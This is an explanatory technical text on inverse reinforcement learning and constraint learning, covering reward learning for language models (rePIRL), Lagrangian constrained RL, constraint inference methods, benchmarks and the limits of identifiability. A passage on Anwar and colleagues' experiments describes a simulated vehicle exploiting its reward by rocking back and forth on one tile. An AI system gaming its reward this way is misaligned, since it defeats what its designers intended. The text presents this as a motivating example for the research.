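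The first stage trains a network for $Q$ to match these gradients and to give expert actions higher values than slightly altered ones, then estimates $V$ from $Q$. The gradients show how $Q$ varies between actions in one state, but they leave an unknown offset $b(s)$ for each state, which the second stage chooses. The third stage calculates the reward from the soft Bellman equation and fits a reward network to the calculated values. Each stage runs once, on recorded data only.

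The unknown offset is the same ambiguity that potential shaping produces. Adding $b(s)$ to both $Q$ and $V$ changes the reward by $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$, and demonstrations from a single environment cannot reveal this change. The second stage chooses an offset by favoring small rewards and requiring a value of zero in final states. Favoring small rewards is a convention, and the expert's true reward need not follow it.

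The method took 1.9 hours on a set of simulated kitchen tasks, including the time to train the diffusion policy. The fastest alternative took 3.3 hours, and the method of Zeng and colleagues took 18.4. On the robot hand with a pen, the times were 1.7, 3.8 and 18.5 hours, respectively. The method outputs only a reward, so getting a policy as well still requires solving one reinforcement learning problem.

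The researchers did this in the mazes and the kitchen, and the new policies matched or beat most of those from other methods. But they trained and tested the policies in the original environments, where the log of the expert's policy would also work as a reward. The correlation between the learned and true rewards is better evidence. It averaged 0.77 on the same states and actions, compared with 0.69 for the method of Zeng and colleagues and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Performance fell with fewer demonstrations because the first stage relies on expert actions to anchor its values.

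### The loop on language models

A language model writes a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We can treat this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transitions are deterministic because each action appends one token to the text. The demonstrations are texts by an expert. The reward step raises their scores and lowers the scores of the learner's own texts, and the policy step trains the learner to write texts that score well.

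*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to problems in mathematics and programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as the expert and wrote four solutions for each of 7,000 problems in each subject. The learners were two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base. The reward was a *process reward model*, which scores every token instead of only the final answer. It started as a copy of the learner with an extra output for the score.

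In each round, the learner writes four solutions to every problem in a batch. The reward step compares these with the expert's solutions, using the importance weights from guided cost learning to correct for the learner not being soft-optimal. The weights are difficult to use with long texts. If two 1,000-token texts have the same total reward but average token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, the second gets about 70,000 times the weight of the first. Wu and colleagues calculate the weights on a logarithmic scale for numerical stability. They also update the reward using the average score per token, so that the learner can't exploit the total.

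The loop was unstable in early trials, so Wu and colleagues check the learner's answers and move its correct solutions to the expert's side, leaving only failed solutions as the contrast. Otherwise, the reward step would lower the score of a correct solution just because the learner wrote it. This helps, but it uses information that the demonstrations do not contain. In the main experiments, the policy step also uses a direct reward for correct answers, weighted 10 or 20 times as heavily as the learned reward. The natural comparison is therefore RLOO, which trains the policy in the same way but with only the direct reward. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

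| Model and subject | Before training | Copying the expert | RLOO | rePIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 28.4 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 22.5 | 21.4 | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 30.5 | 25.7 | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 34.0 | 31.5 | 35.5 | 39.8 |

rePIRL did best in every row, but some of the differences are small. In the first row, it leads RLOO by 1.8 points. About 1.3 of these come from the AIME 2024 competition, which has only 30 problems, where rePIRL solved three and RLOO one. The gains in programming are larger. Training the 3B model on mathematics took 13.3 hours with rePIRL and 9 with RLOO.

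Wu and colleagues also froze the reward learned with Qwen3-4B and used it to train a fresh copy of that model on another set of mathematics problems, with no direct reward for correct answers. The new model did about as well as one trained with the direct reward. This is good evidence that a new learner can use the reward, at least if it starts from the same base model and works on similar problems. It is weaker evidence that the reward came from the expert's texts, because the checked answers had also shaped it.

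Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward learned together with a policy depends on that policy's behaviour, so people cannot easily inspect it, correct it or use it for another system. They call the result "Alignment Waste" because developers have to repeat the work for each new model. They propose learning the reward from a fixed set of expert data without training any policy. People and automated tests would then check the reward for errors and repair them before anyone uses it.

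The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments that compare the two approaches. Tests of frozen adversarial rewards by Diwan and colleagues support the complaint about reuse, but TRIRL and rePIRL show that some rewards from a loop can train a new learner. Inspection is a separate difficulty, because a reward network with four billion parameters is hard to interpret whether or not a policy was trained alongside it. Malomgré and Simoens accept that the most capable deep models are also the hardest to edit, and they suggest building the reward from smaller parts that people can check one at a time.

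Leaving out the policy step also removes a useful check on the learned reward. A reward learned only from good examples can be too high in situations the examples do not cover. Malomgré and Simoens illustrate this with a toy world in which the learned reward is too high in a region without expert data, and an audit has to find the error. In the loop, a learner that maximises the reward is likely to visit such a region if it can reach one, and the next reward step then lowers the reward there.

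## Learning constraints when the reward is known

Sometimes an engineer can write down what an agent should achieve but not everything it should avoid. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The lower bridge is shorter, so an agent trained in a simulator will use it, but in the real world a lion is standing there. The expert takes the longer route. An observer who knows that the task rewards short routes can infer that the expert had some reason to avoid the lower bridge.

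Constraint learning takes the reward as given and infers from the demonstrations what the expert must not do. It is also called inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

### Maximising reward under a constraint

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to the Markov decision process, separate from the reward, and puts a limit $\delta$ on its expected total. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that a policy earns on average and $V_c(\pi)$ is the total cost, the problem is

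$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le\delta.$$

The usual way to solve it is to turn the constraint into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_\pi\; V_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi)-\delta\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the learner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r-\lambda c$. If the resulting policy's cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, and if the cost is below the limit, it lowers $\lambda$. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the original one.

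Suppose a courier can cross a bridge, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, or take the main road, with a reward of 1 and no cost. The limit on average cost is 0.25, so the courier may use the bridge on a quarter of trips. The bridge is the better choice only when $\lambda$ is below 2. If each round adds the cost minus the limit to $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ climbs from zero past 2 and then moves up and down around that value. From then on, the courier crosses the bridge in one round out of four. Each round's policy is wrong by itself, since it always takes the bridge or never does, but the average of these policies meets the limit exactly and earns a reward of 1.5 per trip. A soft-optimal courier needs only one policy, because $\lambda=3.10$ makes the probability of taking the bridge 0.25.

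A *hard* constraint must hold on every trajectory, while a *soft* constraint has to hold only on average. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a limit of three units of energy. If the limit is hard, no trip may use more than three units, but if it is soft, some trips may use five as long as the average stays at or below three. When costs can't be negative, a limit of zero gives a hard constraint and a positive limit gives a soft one.

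Hard constraints are difficult to enforce with a penalty. Even with $\lambda=10$, a soft-optimal courier would cross the bridge about once in 3,000 trips, so a strict ban requires removing the crossing from the available actions. If transitions are random, that may still not be enough, because the agent can enter a forbidden state by chance.

### From the reward loop to the constraint loop

Constraint learning infers constraints from the reward that the expert gave up. If the courier knows about the bridge and still takes the main road, something other than the known reward must explain the choice. The learner therefore looks for a constraint that the expert satisfies and that rules out the higher-reward behaviour.

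This argument works only if the reward is known. Gaurav and colleagues point out that otherwise we couldn't tell whether the expert was obeying a constraint, maximising a different reward, or doing both. The reward may come from a designer, or from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations recorded before the constraint applied.

Most methods use a loop like the one for learning rewards.

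| | Learning a reward | Learning a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Demonstrations | Demonstrations and the reward |
| Inner loop | Train a policy on the current reward | Train a policy on the known reward under the current constraint |
| Outer loop | Raise the reward where the expert goes more often than the learner | Raise the cost where the learner goes more often than the expert |
| Quantities to optimise | Reward and policy | Constraint, multiplier and policy |

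The multiplier adds a third level of optimisation. For each candidate constraint, the inner loop has to find the right $\lambda$, and it has to train a policy for each $\lambda$ it tries. The inner loop can therefore oscillate even while the constraint stays fixed, as it did for the courier. It can also take more computation than the policy step in reward learning.

### Forbidding what the expert would probably have done

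The maximum entropy model gives a simple way to choose a constraint. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start from its rule that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. A hard constraint $C$ removes every trajectory that breaks it and leaves the rest with

$$p(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau'\text{ permitted by }C}e^{r(\tau')}.$$

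The reward is known, so the numerator is fixed, and only shrinking $Z(C)$ can make the demonstrations more probable. The best constraint therefore removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated trajectory.

Suppose the courier has two more routes, a lane with a reward of 0 and a coast road with a reward of −2. On ten recorded trips, the courier took the main road seven times and the lane three times.

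| Route | Reward | Trips | Probability without constraints | Probability if the bridge is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 3 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Main road | 1 | 7 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Lane | 0 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Coast road | −2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Forbidding the bridge rules out trips that held 84 per cent of the probability, which makes every recorded trip 6.2 times as likely. Forbidding the coast road as well would raise the likelihood a little further, although the courier may avoid it only because it is slow. A learner that could combine constraints freely would maximise the likelihood by forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations.

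Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time. Each constraint forbids a single state, action or feature, and the algorithm picks the one that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when the next constraint would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model by less than a threshold. Removing a fraction $q$ of the remaining probability reduces this divergence by $-\log(1-q)$, so their threshold of 0.1 means a new constraint must remove at least 9.5 per cent. The algorithm forbids the bridge, which reduces the divergence by 1.83, but leaves the coast road available because forbidding it would reduce the divergence by only 0.04.

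Finding the best combination of constraints is computationally hard, but choosing them greedily is guaranteed to remove at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best combination of the same size. For two constraints, the guarantee rises to 75 per cent.

In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found forbidden states, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and the agent would rarely have made that move anyway. The algorithm produced more false constraints when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations.

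The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, having learned the reward from walks through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the middle of the obstacle but not all of its squares, and it wrongly marked three squares elsewhere. The squares it found were enough to make walking through the rest of the obstacle unlikely.

The method needs demonstrations without violations. If the courier had crossed the bridge once in 1,000 trips, the algorithm could not learn a constraint against crossing it. The method also needs finite sets of states and actions and known transitions. Its probability model is exact only when the transitions are deterministic.

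### Training a classifier of permitted actions

A robot with continuous joint positions has too many states to consider one by one. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of constraints with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which should output a number near one for permitted state-action pairs and near zero for forbidden ones. The score of a trajectory, $\zeta(\tau)$, is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single forbidden step brings it close to zero. If trajectories have probabilities proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}\zeta(\tau)$, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

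$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big].$$

This is the maximum entropy gradient from earlier, with $\log\zeta$ added to the known reward. Because $\zeta$ is at most one, $\log\zeta$ is never positive, and the network can only penalise behaviour.

The network could still overfit by giving low scores to everything the expert didn't do. To discourage this, the method favours scores near one by subtracting a sparsity penalty proportional to $|1-\zeta(\tau)|$ for both expert and learner trajectories.

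The policy step uses $1-\zeta$ as the cost and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. The constraints are meant to be hard, but the network never outputs exactly one, so no policy could meet a cost limit of zero. Anwar and colleagues therefore use a very small positive limit. To avoid training a new policy for every change to the network, they reuse the learner's trajectories for several updates and weight each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. They stop reusing the trajectories when the old policy differs too much from the one the new scores imply. In tests on a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, both the weights and this stopping rule mattered for good results.

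In one experiment, a vehicle on a track earned a reward of 3 each time it drove onto certain tiles. The designers wanted it to drive round the track, but it could earn more by moving back and forth on one tile. Other experiments used the half-cheetah and the simulated ant, which move backwards more easily than forwards. They were not allowed to go more than three units behind the origin. The method matched the expert's performance, but so did an adversarial baseline that added $\log\zeta$ directly to the reward.

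The difference appeared when the researchers transferred the ant's learned constraint to two other robots, a simple point robot with a different reward and an ant with two disabled legs. With the constraint from Anwar and colleagues, both reached expert-level performance. With the baseline's constraint, they committed no violations but earned less reward than agents trained without any constraint, which suggests that the baseline's constraint forbade too much. Good imitation by the first ant was therefore weak evidence that the learned constraint was correct, just as good imitation is weak evidence that a learned reward is correct.

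### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, don't assume any model of how the expert chooses. They want the learner to earn as much as possible while being at least as safe as the expert under every constraint in some class $\mathcal C$:

$$\min_\pi\; V_r(\pi_E)-V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\big[V_c(\pi)-V_c(\pi_E)\big]\le0.$$

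Adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$ gives

$$V_r(\pi_E)-V_r(\pi)+\lambda\big[V_c(\pi)-V_c(\pi_E)\big]=V_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-V_{r-\lambda c}(\pi).$$

The right-hand side is the expert's lead over the learner under the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$. The policy player tries to reduce this lead, and the constraint and multiplier try to increase it. As in the game for learning rewards, a minimax argument lets us change the order of the players, which produces the three-level problem

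$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_\pi\;\big[V_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-V_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big].$$

The survey by Liu and colleagues uses a version of this objective with an entropy term to describe constraint learning in general. Unlike in imitation, the learner in this game does not have to match the expert, so it may be safer than the expert.

Each round has two steps:

1. Policy step: find the policy $\pi_i$ that earns the most reward without exceeding the expert's own cost under the current constraint $c_i$.
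2. Constraint step: use a no-regret method to choose a constraint under which the policies found so far cost more than the expert.

The guarantee follows from the same kind of argument as the one for rewards. Let $c^*$ be the true constraint, $T$ the length of the task, and $\bar\epsilon$ the constraint player's average regret, measured per time step. The regret bound holds for every fixed constraint in $\mathcal C$, including $c^*$, so over $N$ rounds

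$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[V_{c^*}(\pi_i)-V_{c^*}(\pi_E)\big]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[V_{c_i}(\pi_i)-V_{c_i}(\pi_E)\big]+\bar\epsilon T\;\le\;\bar\epsilon T.$$

The last step holds because every $\pi_i$ stays within the limit for its round. At least one policy does as well as the average, so its true cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\bar\epsilon T$. It also earns at least as much reward as the expert, because the expert's policy was permitted in every round. As the number of rounds grows, $\bar\epsilon$ goes to zero.

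This result requires that $\mathcal C$ contains the true constraint, that the policy step finds the best permitted policy, and that the demonstrations reveal the expert's costs exactly, but the expert need not be optimal. It guarantees that one of the learned constraints leads to a good policy, but not that this constraint resembles $c^*$. It doesn't identify which round learns that constraint, so the algorithm selects one using validation data.

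### The ant experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the game on a simulated ant that earns reward for moving forwards. One constraint limited its speed to 0.75, and the other required its sideways coordinate to be at least half its forward coordinate. The experts were policies trained with the true constraint, and each provided 20 trajectories. The learner considered only linear functions of the speed or position, which made the search much easier than with an unrestricted neural network.

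The practical algorithm needed several changes. It updates the multiplier with a controller that also responds to the violation's current size and rate of change, which dampens oscillations. Each policy step starts from a behavioural clone of the expert to reduce interaction with the environment. Early in training, a poor constraint may assign the expert such a low cost that the learner cannot make progress within the limit, so the algorithm starts with a looser limit and gradually tightens it.

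The table compares the first and tenth rounds with a single-pass method, based on work by Chou and colleagues, that collects higher-reward trajectories once and then fits a constraint. Reward and true cost are relative to the expert, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Constraint and method | Error in the constraint | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
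| Position, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, single pass | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, single pass | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

By round 10, the learner had found both constraints almost exactly. It earned more reward than the expert in both tasks, with a lower cost in the position task and a slightly higher one in the speed task. Since the single-pass method fitted its constraint in the same way, the comparison suggests repeatedly retraining the policy helped. But Kim and colleagues had to replace the original method's sampling procedure, which was impractical for a task this long, so the result is weaker evidence about the method as Chou and colleagues designed it.

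A repeat of the experiments used experts whose actions contained random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the speed task and 0.5 in the position task. The learner no longer recovered the exact constraints, but its policies received more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe. This agrees with the guarantee that the learned policy will be about as safe as the expert, even if the expert performs the task badly.

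### Learning limits that hold on average

Hard-constraint methods would give the wrong result for the courier who uses the bridge on a quarter of trips. Those trips show that the bridge is not forbidden, but a courier with no constraint would use it far more often. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extended Scobee and Sastry's approach to soft constraints and random transitions. According to Gaurav and colleagues, the extended method learns a penalty that makes costly trajectories less likely, rather than a limit on the average cost.

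Their own method learns such a limit. It fixes $\beta$, the limit on the expected cost, in advance and learns only the cost function, because multiplying both by the same number gives an equivalent constraint. The policy step finds the best policy within the limit and adds it to a set $\Pi$. The constraint step then solves

$$\max_c\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}V_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi_E)\le\beta.$$

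The constraint-learning step raises the cost of the lowest-cost policy found so far while keeping the expert's cost within the limit. Gaurav and colleagues prove that alternating this step with policy learning ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert, if there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward.

The proof uses a cost proportional to the reward. Any policy that earns more than the expert therefore also costs more, so a constraint on this cost can always rule it out. But such a constraint only forbids earning more than the expert. For the courier with two routes and a limit of 0.25, costs of 0.5 for the bridge and 0.17 for the main road lead to the same behaviour as the true costs of 1 and 0. The theorem therefore covers recovering the expert's policy, and evidence that the method recovers constraints has to come from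 experiments.

The practical version gives up the theorem's guarantee. It maximises the cost of a mixture of past policies, which is easier than finding the lowest-cost policy each time. Using only the latest policy could lead to cycles, as it can when learning a reward. The learner's trajectories also increasingly resemble the expert's, so the constraint step pushes the cost of the same states both up and down. To reduce this problem, the method gives less weight to trajectories that look like the expert's, which helped slightly. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a 2024 method by Peng and Billard that handles the overlap by first identifying reliably infeasible states and then training the classifier on them.

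Gaurav and colleagues also use a fixed penalty instead of a Lagrange multiplier in the constraint step. The penalty applies only when the expert exceeds the limit. In a gridworld, the version with a multiplier oscillated, and the share of demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint fell after a good start. That version's final constraint was noisy but still reasonable.

The next table gives the mean squared error between learned and true constraints, averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

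| Task | Adversarial baseline | Anwar and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Gridworld B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Pole balancing, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Pole balancing, stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The soft-constraint method had the lowest error on every task. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that the hard-constraint method may have needed more tuning, and its designers had tested it only on simpler constraints. On the half-cheetah, the hard-constraint method imitated the expert's movements better on average, even though its constraint was much less accurate, but the results varied widely between runs. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that the policy step of their soft-constraint method failed to find the best policy under a nearly correct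 constraint.

A little randomness in the environment made the constraint easier to learn. In Gridworld A, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when one move in ten went in a random direction, because the agents visited more states. When half the moves were random, the demonstrations became noisier and the error returned to 0.08.

### How reliable the methods are

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on the same tasks. Five tasks used simulated robots that had to stay out of part of their environment. Two used recordings of traffic on German motorways, with a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum distance of 20 metres between cars. The researchers chose the constraints and trained experts to obey them, so they could check the learners against the true constraints.

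The methods were an adversarial method, a plain classifier of expert and learner behaviour, the maximum entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, and a new Bayesian method that learns a probability distribution over constraints. The table shows the percentage of test runs that violated the true constraint.

| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
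| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Motorway, speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Motorway, distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

No method was best everywhere, and all of them broke the constraint in at least 39 per cent of runs on the pendulum and the swimmer. A method can also have a low violation rate and still perform poorly. The adversarial method had the fewest violations on the motorway, but it often drove off the road and earned rewards of about −19 and −17 on the two tasks, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for the Bayesian method. On the ant, it avoided violations but earned about half as much reward as the Bayesian method.

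These experiments used demonstrations without violations. In a further test, Liu and colleagues made the experts take random actions, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained a violation. The learners' violation rates rose and their rewards fell as this percentage increased. The maximum entropy method was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent.

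The benchmark's robot and motorway scores depend on both the learned constraint and the policy trained under it. To look at the constraints directly, the researchers used 7-by-7 gridworlds with four different arrangements of forbidden squares. All the methods except the adversarial one produced policies that matched the expert's well. But the learned constraints differed greatly from the true ones and usually forbade too many squares, even when the method penalized the size of the constraint.

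## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about a constraint

If we know the reward, we can tell that the courier who avoids the bridge is obeying some constraint rather than preferring slow roads, but we can't tell exactly what the constraint forbids. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with three different forbidden regions that explain a single path across a grid equally well. Only the squares in the central row account for the path's extra steps. Forbidding or permitting the squares in the top and bottom rows would have little effect on the agent.

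The courier's ten trips likewise don't show whether the coast road is forbidden. The courier never took it, but a soft-optimal courier forbidden only from using the bridge would take it on just 3.5 per cent of trips. The chance of seeing no such trip in ten is therefore 70 per cent, and in 100 it is still about 3 per cent. If the courier always takes the best permitted route, no number of trips can show whether the coast road is forbidden. As Kim and colleagues point out, when two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them.

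### Forbidding everything the expert did not do

Many constraint-learning methods make this ambiguity worse, because they lean towards the largest constraint that fits. The constraint step raises the cost of states that the learner visits more often than the expert, and a learner that maximises reward plus entropy has some chance of visiting every reachable state. An ideal classifier gives state $s$ the same score as in adversarial imitation, with the sign reversed:

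$$\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

If the expert never visits $s$, the score is infinite, however rarely the learner goes there. The coast road therefore gets the same score as the bridge. Kim and colleagues warn that a constraint learned this way forbids everything the expert did not do, whether or not it is unsafe, and would probably work badly with a new reward. If the courier's next delivery were on the coast, the learner would have no permitted route.

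The usual remedy is to prefer small constraints. Scobee and Sastry did this by adding constraints one at a time, and Anwar and colleagues used a sparsity penalty. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm therefore left the coast road open, but it would have reached the same answer from the same ten trips if the road really were closed. A small constraint leaves the learner freer on new tasks, including free to do forbidden things that the expert had no reason to try.

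Another approach is to forbid only behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) assumes that the expert is optimal among all permitted behaviours. The method replaces the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration with others, then adds the reward for the new stretch to the value of the best permitted continuation. If the total exceeds the expert's, at least one of the new steps must break the constraint, since otherwise the expert would have taken them. The bridge gives a higher total than the expert's route and the coast road does not, so only the bridge counts as forbidden.

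The method learns a model of the environment from the expert's transitions and tries small changes to the expert's actions inside that model, so nobody has to run an unsafe policy to collect data. It then trains a neural network to give a high average cost to the changed sequences that seem to earn more reward than the expert's. Averaging is a compromise, because higher reward does not show which step broke the constraint.

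In four simulated mazes, the learned forbidden region had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, a method that also used data from possibly unsafe policies, scored 0.425. However, the test counted the highest-scoring 15 per cent of positions as forbidden for every method, so it tested the region's location more than its size. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the new method's constraint had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's.

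### Demonstrations of several tasks

A courier with a delivery on the coast would show whether the coast road is open. Kim and colleagues use this idea in a multi-task version of their game, where the tasks have different known rewards but share the same transitions and constraint. The policy step trains a separate policy for each task, with a cost limit of zero. The constraint step pools the data from the tasks, so a state that looks as if it might be forbidden in one task is treated as allowed if the expert visits it in another. The algorithm considers only constraints under which every expert's expected total cost is at most zero.

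Kim and colleagues argue that experts from enough different tasks would identify the constraint exactly, leaving only one possible direction for the true cost vector $c^*$. If an optimal expert could get more reward by breaking the constraint, its expected cost is exactly at the limit, which is zero. The difference between two such experts' occupancy measures is therefore orthogonal to $c^*$. The argument requires as many experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 65,536 on Abbeel and Ng's grid. The constraint must limit the reward of every expert, no expert may be a mixture of the others, and none may lie on the edge of the set of possible occupancy measures.

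Even this would not be enough to identify the cost exactly when totals are discounted over an infinite horizon. Adding potential shaping to a cost changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the differences between experts stay the same. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification too strong a goal, because a learner needs accurate costs only in states that some reward might lead it to visit.

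Their weaker guarantee assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. To estimate how every constraint in a finite class $\mathcal C$ performs on average, to within $\epsilon$ and with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to see

$$K=O\!\left(\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|\mathcal C|}{\delta}\right)$$

tasks of length $T$. With 1,000 candidate constraints, 100 steps, an error of 0.1 per step and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 4,000 tasks, before an unspecified constant. With enough tasks and rounds, one of the learned constraints leads to policies that are nearly as safe as the experts' and earn nearly as much. This holds on average over new tasks, so the learner could still violate the constraint badly on a rare one.

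Far fewer tasks were enough in the experiment. The simulated ant had to cross a maze from the left side to one of several cells on the right. It could pass through the walls, but doing so had a cost that the learner could not observe. With demonstrations of ten tasks, the learner matched the experts' reward and safety after one round, and over further rounds it recovered most of the maze.

A constraint learned from a single task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and averaging them did not work either, nor did taking the highest cost in each place, which keeps every false wall that any single task produces. This comparison is good evidence for pooling the data. The recovered map suggests that the learner could also handle new goals, but the reported scores do not test that directly because they cover the same ten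 tasks that supplied the demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues take the tasks as given, but in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose them. Their experts take short, smooth paths, which tend to touch obstacles. Each contact reveals a point on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces there. The learner fits a Gaussian process to these points to estimate the constraint and its uncertainty everywhere. It then finds the most uncertain point on a plausible boundary and requests a demonstration between a start and a goal that should make the path touch the obstacle there.

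For a simulated quadcopter, the method classified 99.2 per cent of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2 per cent when the starts and goals were random. For a simulated wheeled robot, it scored between 99.6 and 100 per cent on three obstacles, compared with between 94.9 and 99.1 per cent for random choice. The method needs known dynamics and an expert willing to demonstrate whatever the learner asks for.

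### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

Another ambiguity remains even if the expert visits every safe state. Suppose a car drives straight towards a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. From a speed of $v$ it needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second, so a careful driver is never 10 metres from the wall at that speed. We can't tell from the demonstrations whether a rule forbids that state or the driver avoids it only because a crash would follow.

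Control engineers distinguish between these possibilities. The *failure set* $\mathcal F$ contains the states that violate the true constraint, which here means touching the wall. A state is safe if some policy keeps the system out of $\mathcal F$ forever, whatever the disturbances, such as wind. The *backward reachable tube* contains every state that is not safe. For the car, these are the states in which it is touching the wall or is less than $v^2/16$ away from it.

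Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube instead of the failure set $\mathcal F$. Their lemma shows that an expert who must avoid $\mathcal F$ has the same optimal policies as one who must avoid the whole tube. Any policy that avoids the tube also avoids $\mathcal F$, because the tube contains $\mathcal F$. A policy that always avoids $\mathcal F$ must also stay out of the tube, because entering it makes failure unavoidable. The two constraints therefore permit the same policies and have the same optimal ones.

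With disturbances, the second half of this argument holds only if the expert guards against the worst case. An expert who faces only light winds might pass through the tube unharmed.

The lemma shows that demonstrations cannot separate the two sets, and the theorem shows which one an idealised algorithm returns. The expert is soft-optimal for the known reward and never enters $\mathcal F$. The first learner is soft-optimal for the same reward with no constraint, so it has some chance of visiting every state. The expert visits exactly the states outside the tube. The best classifier's score, $\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, is therefore infinite in the tube and finite elsewhere, so after one round the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube.

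The same calculation made the coast road look forbidden. It gives the tube here only because the theorem assumes that the expert visits every safe state. If a safe clearing lies behind a ring of obstacles, the expert can never reach it, so the classifier marks it as forbidden too. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. With several tasks, the demonstrations only have to cover the safe states collectively.

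The theorem also depends on how the algorithm chooses among constraints. Suppose the courier's bridge has an approach ramp where nobody can turn round. Forbidding the ramp rules out the same trips as forbidding the bridge, so a method that adds one constraint at a time could add either, and adding the other would then rule out no further trips. A method that favours small constraints can therefore produce a constraint smaller than the tube.

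In its ideal form, the test that Zhang and colleagues propose would not penalise the tube as such. It assigns a value of minus infinity to any state with no permitted continuation, so a car that is bound to crash but has not yet done so never counts as doing better than the expert. In practice, the method estimates these values from the expert's returns, which contain no data from such states.

### Testing the argument on simulated cars

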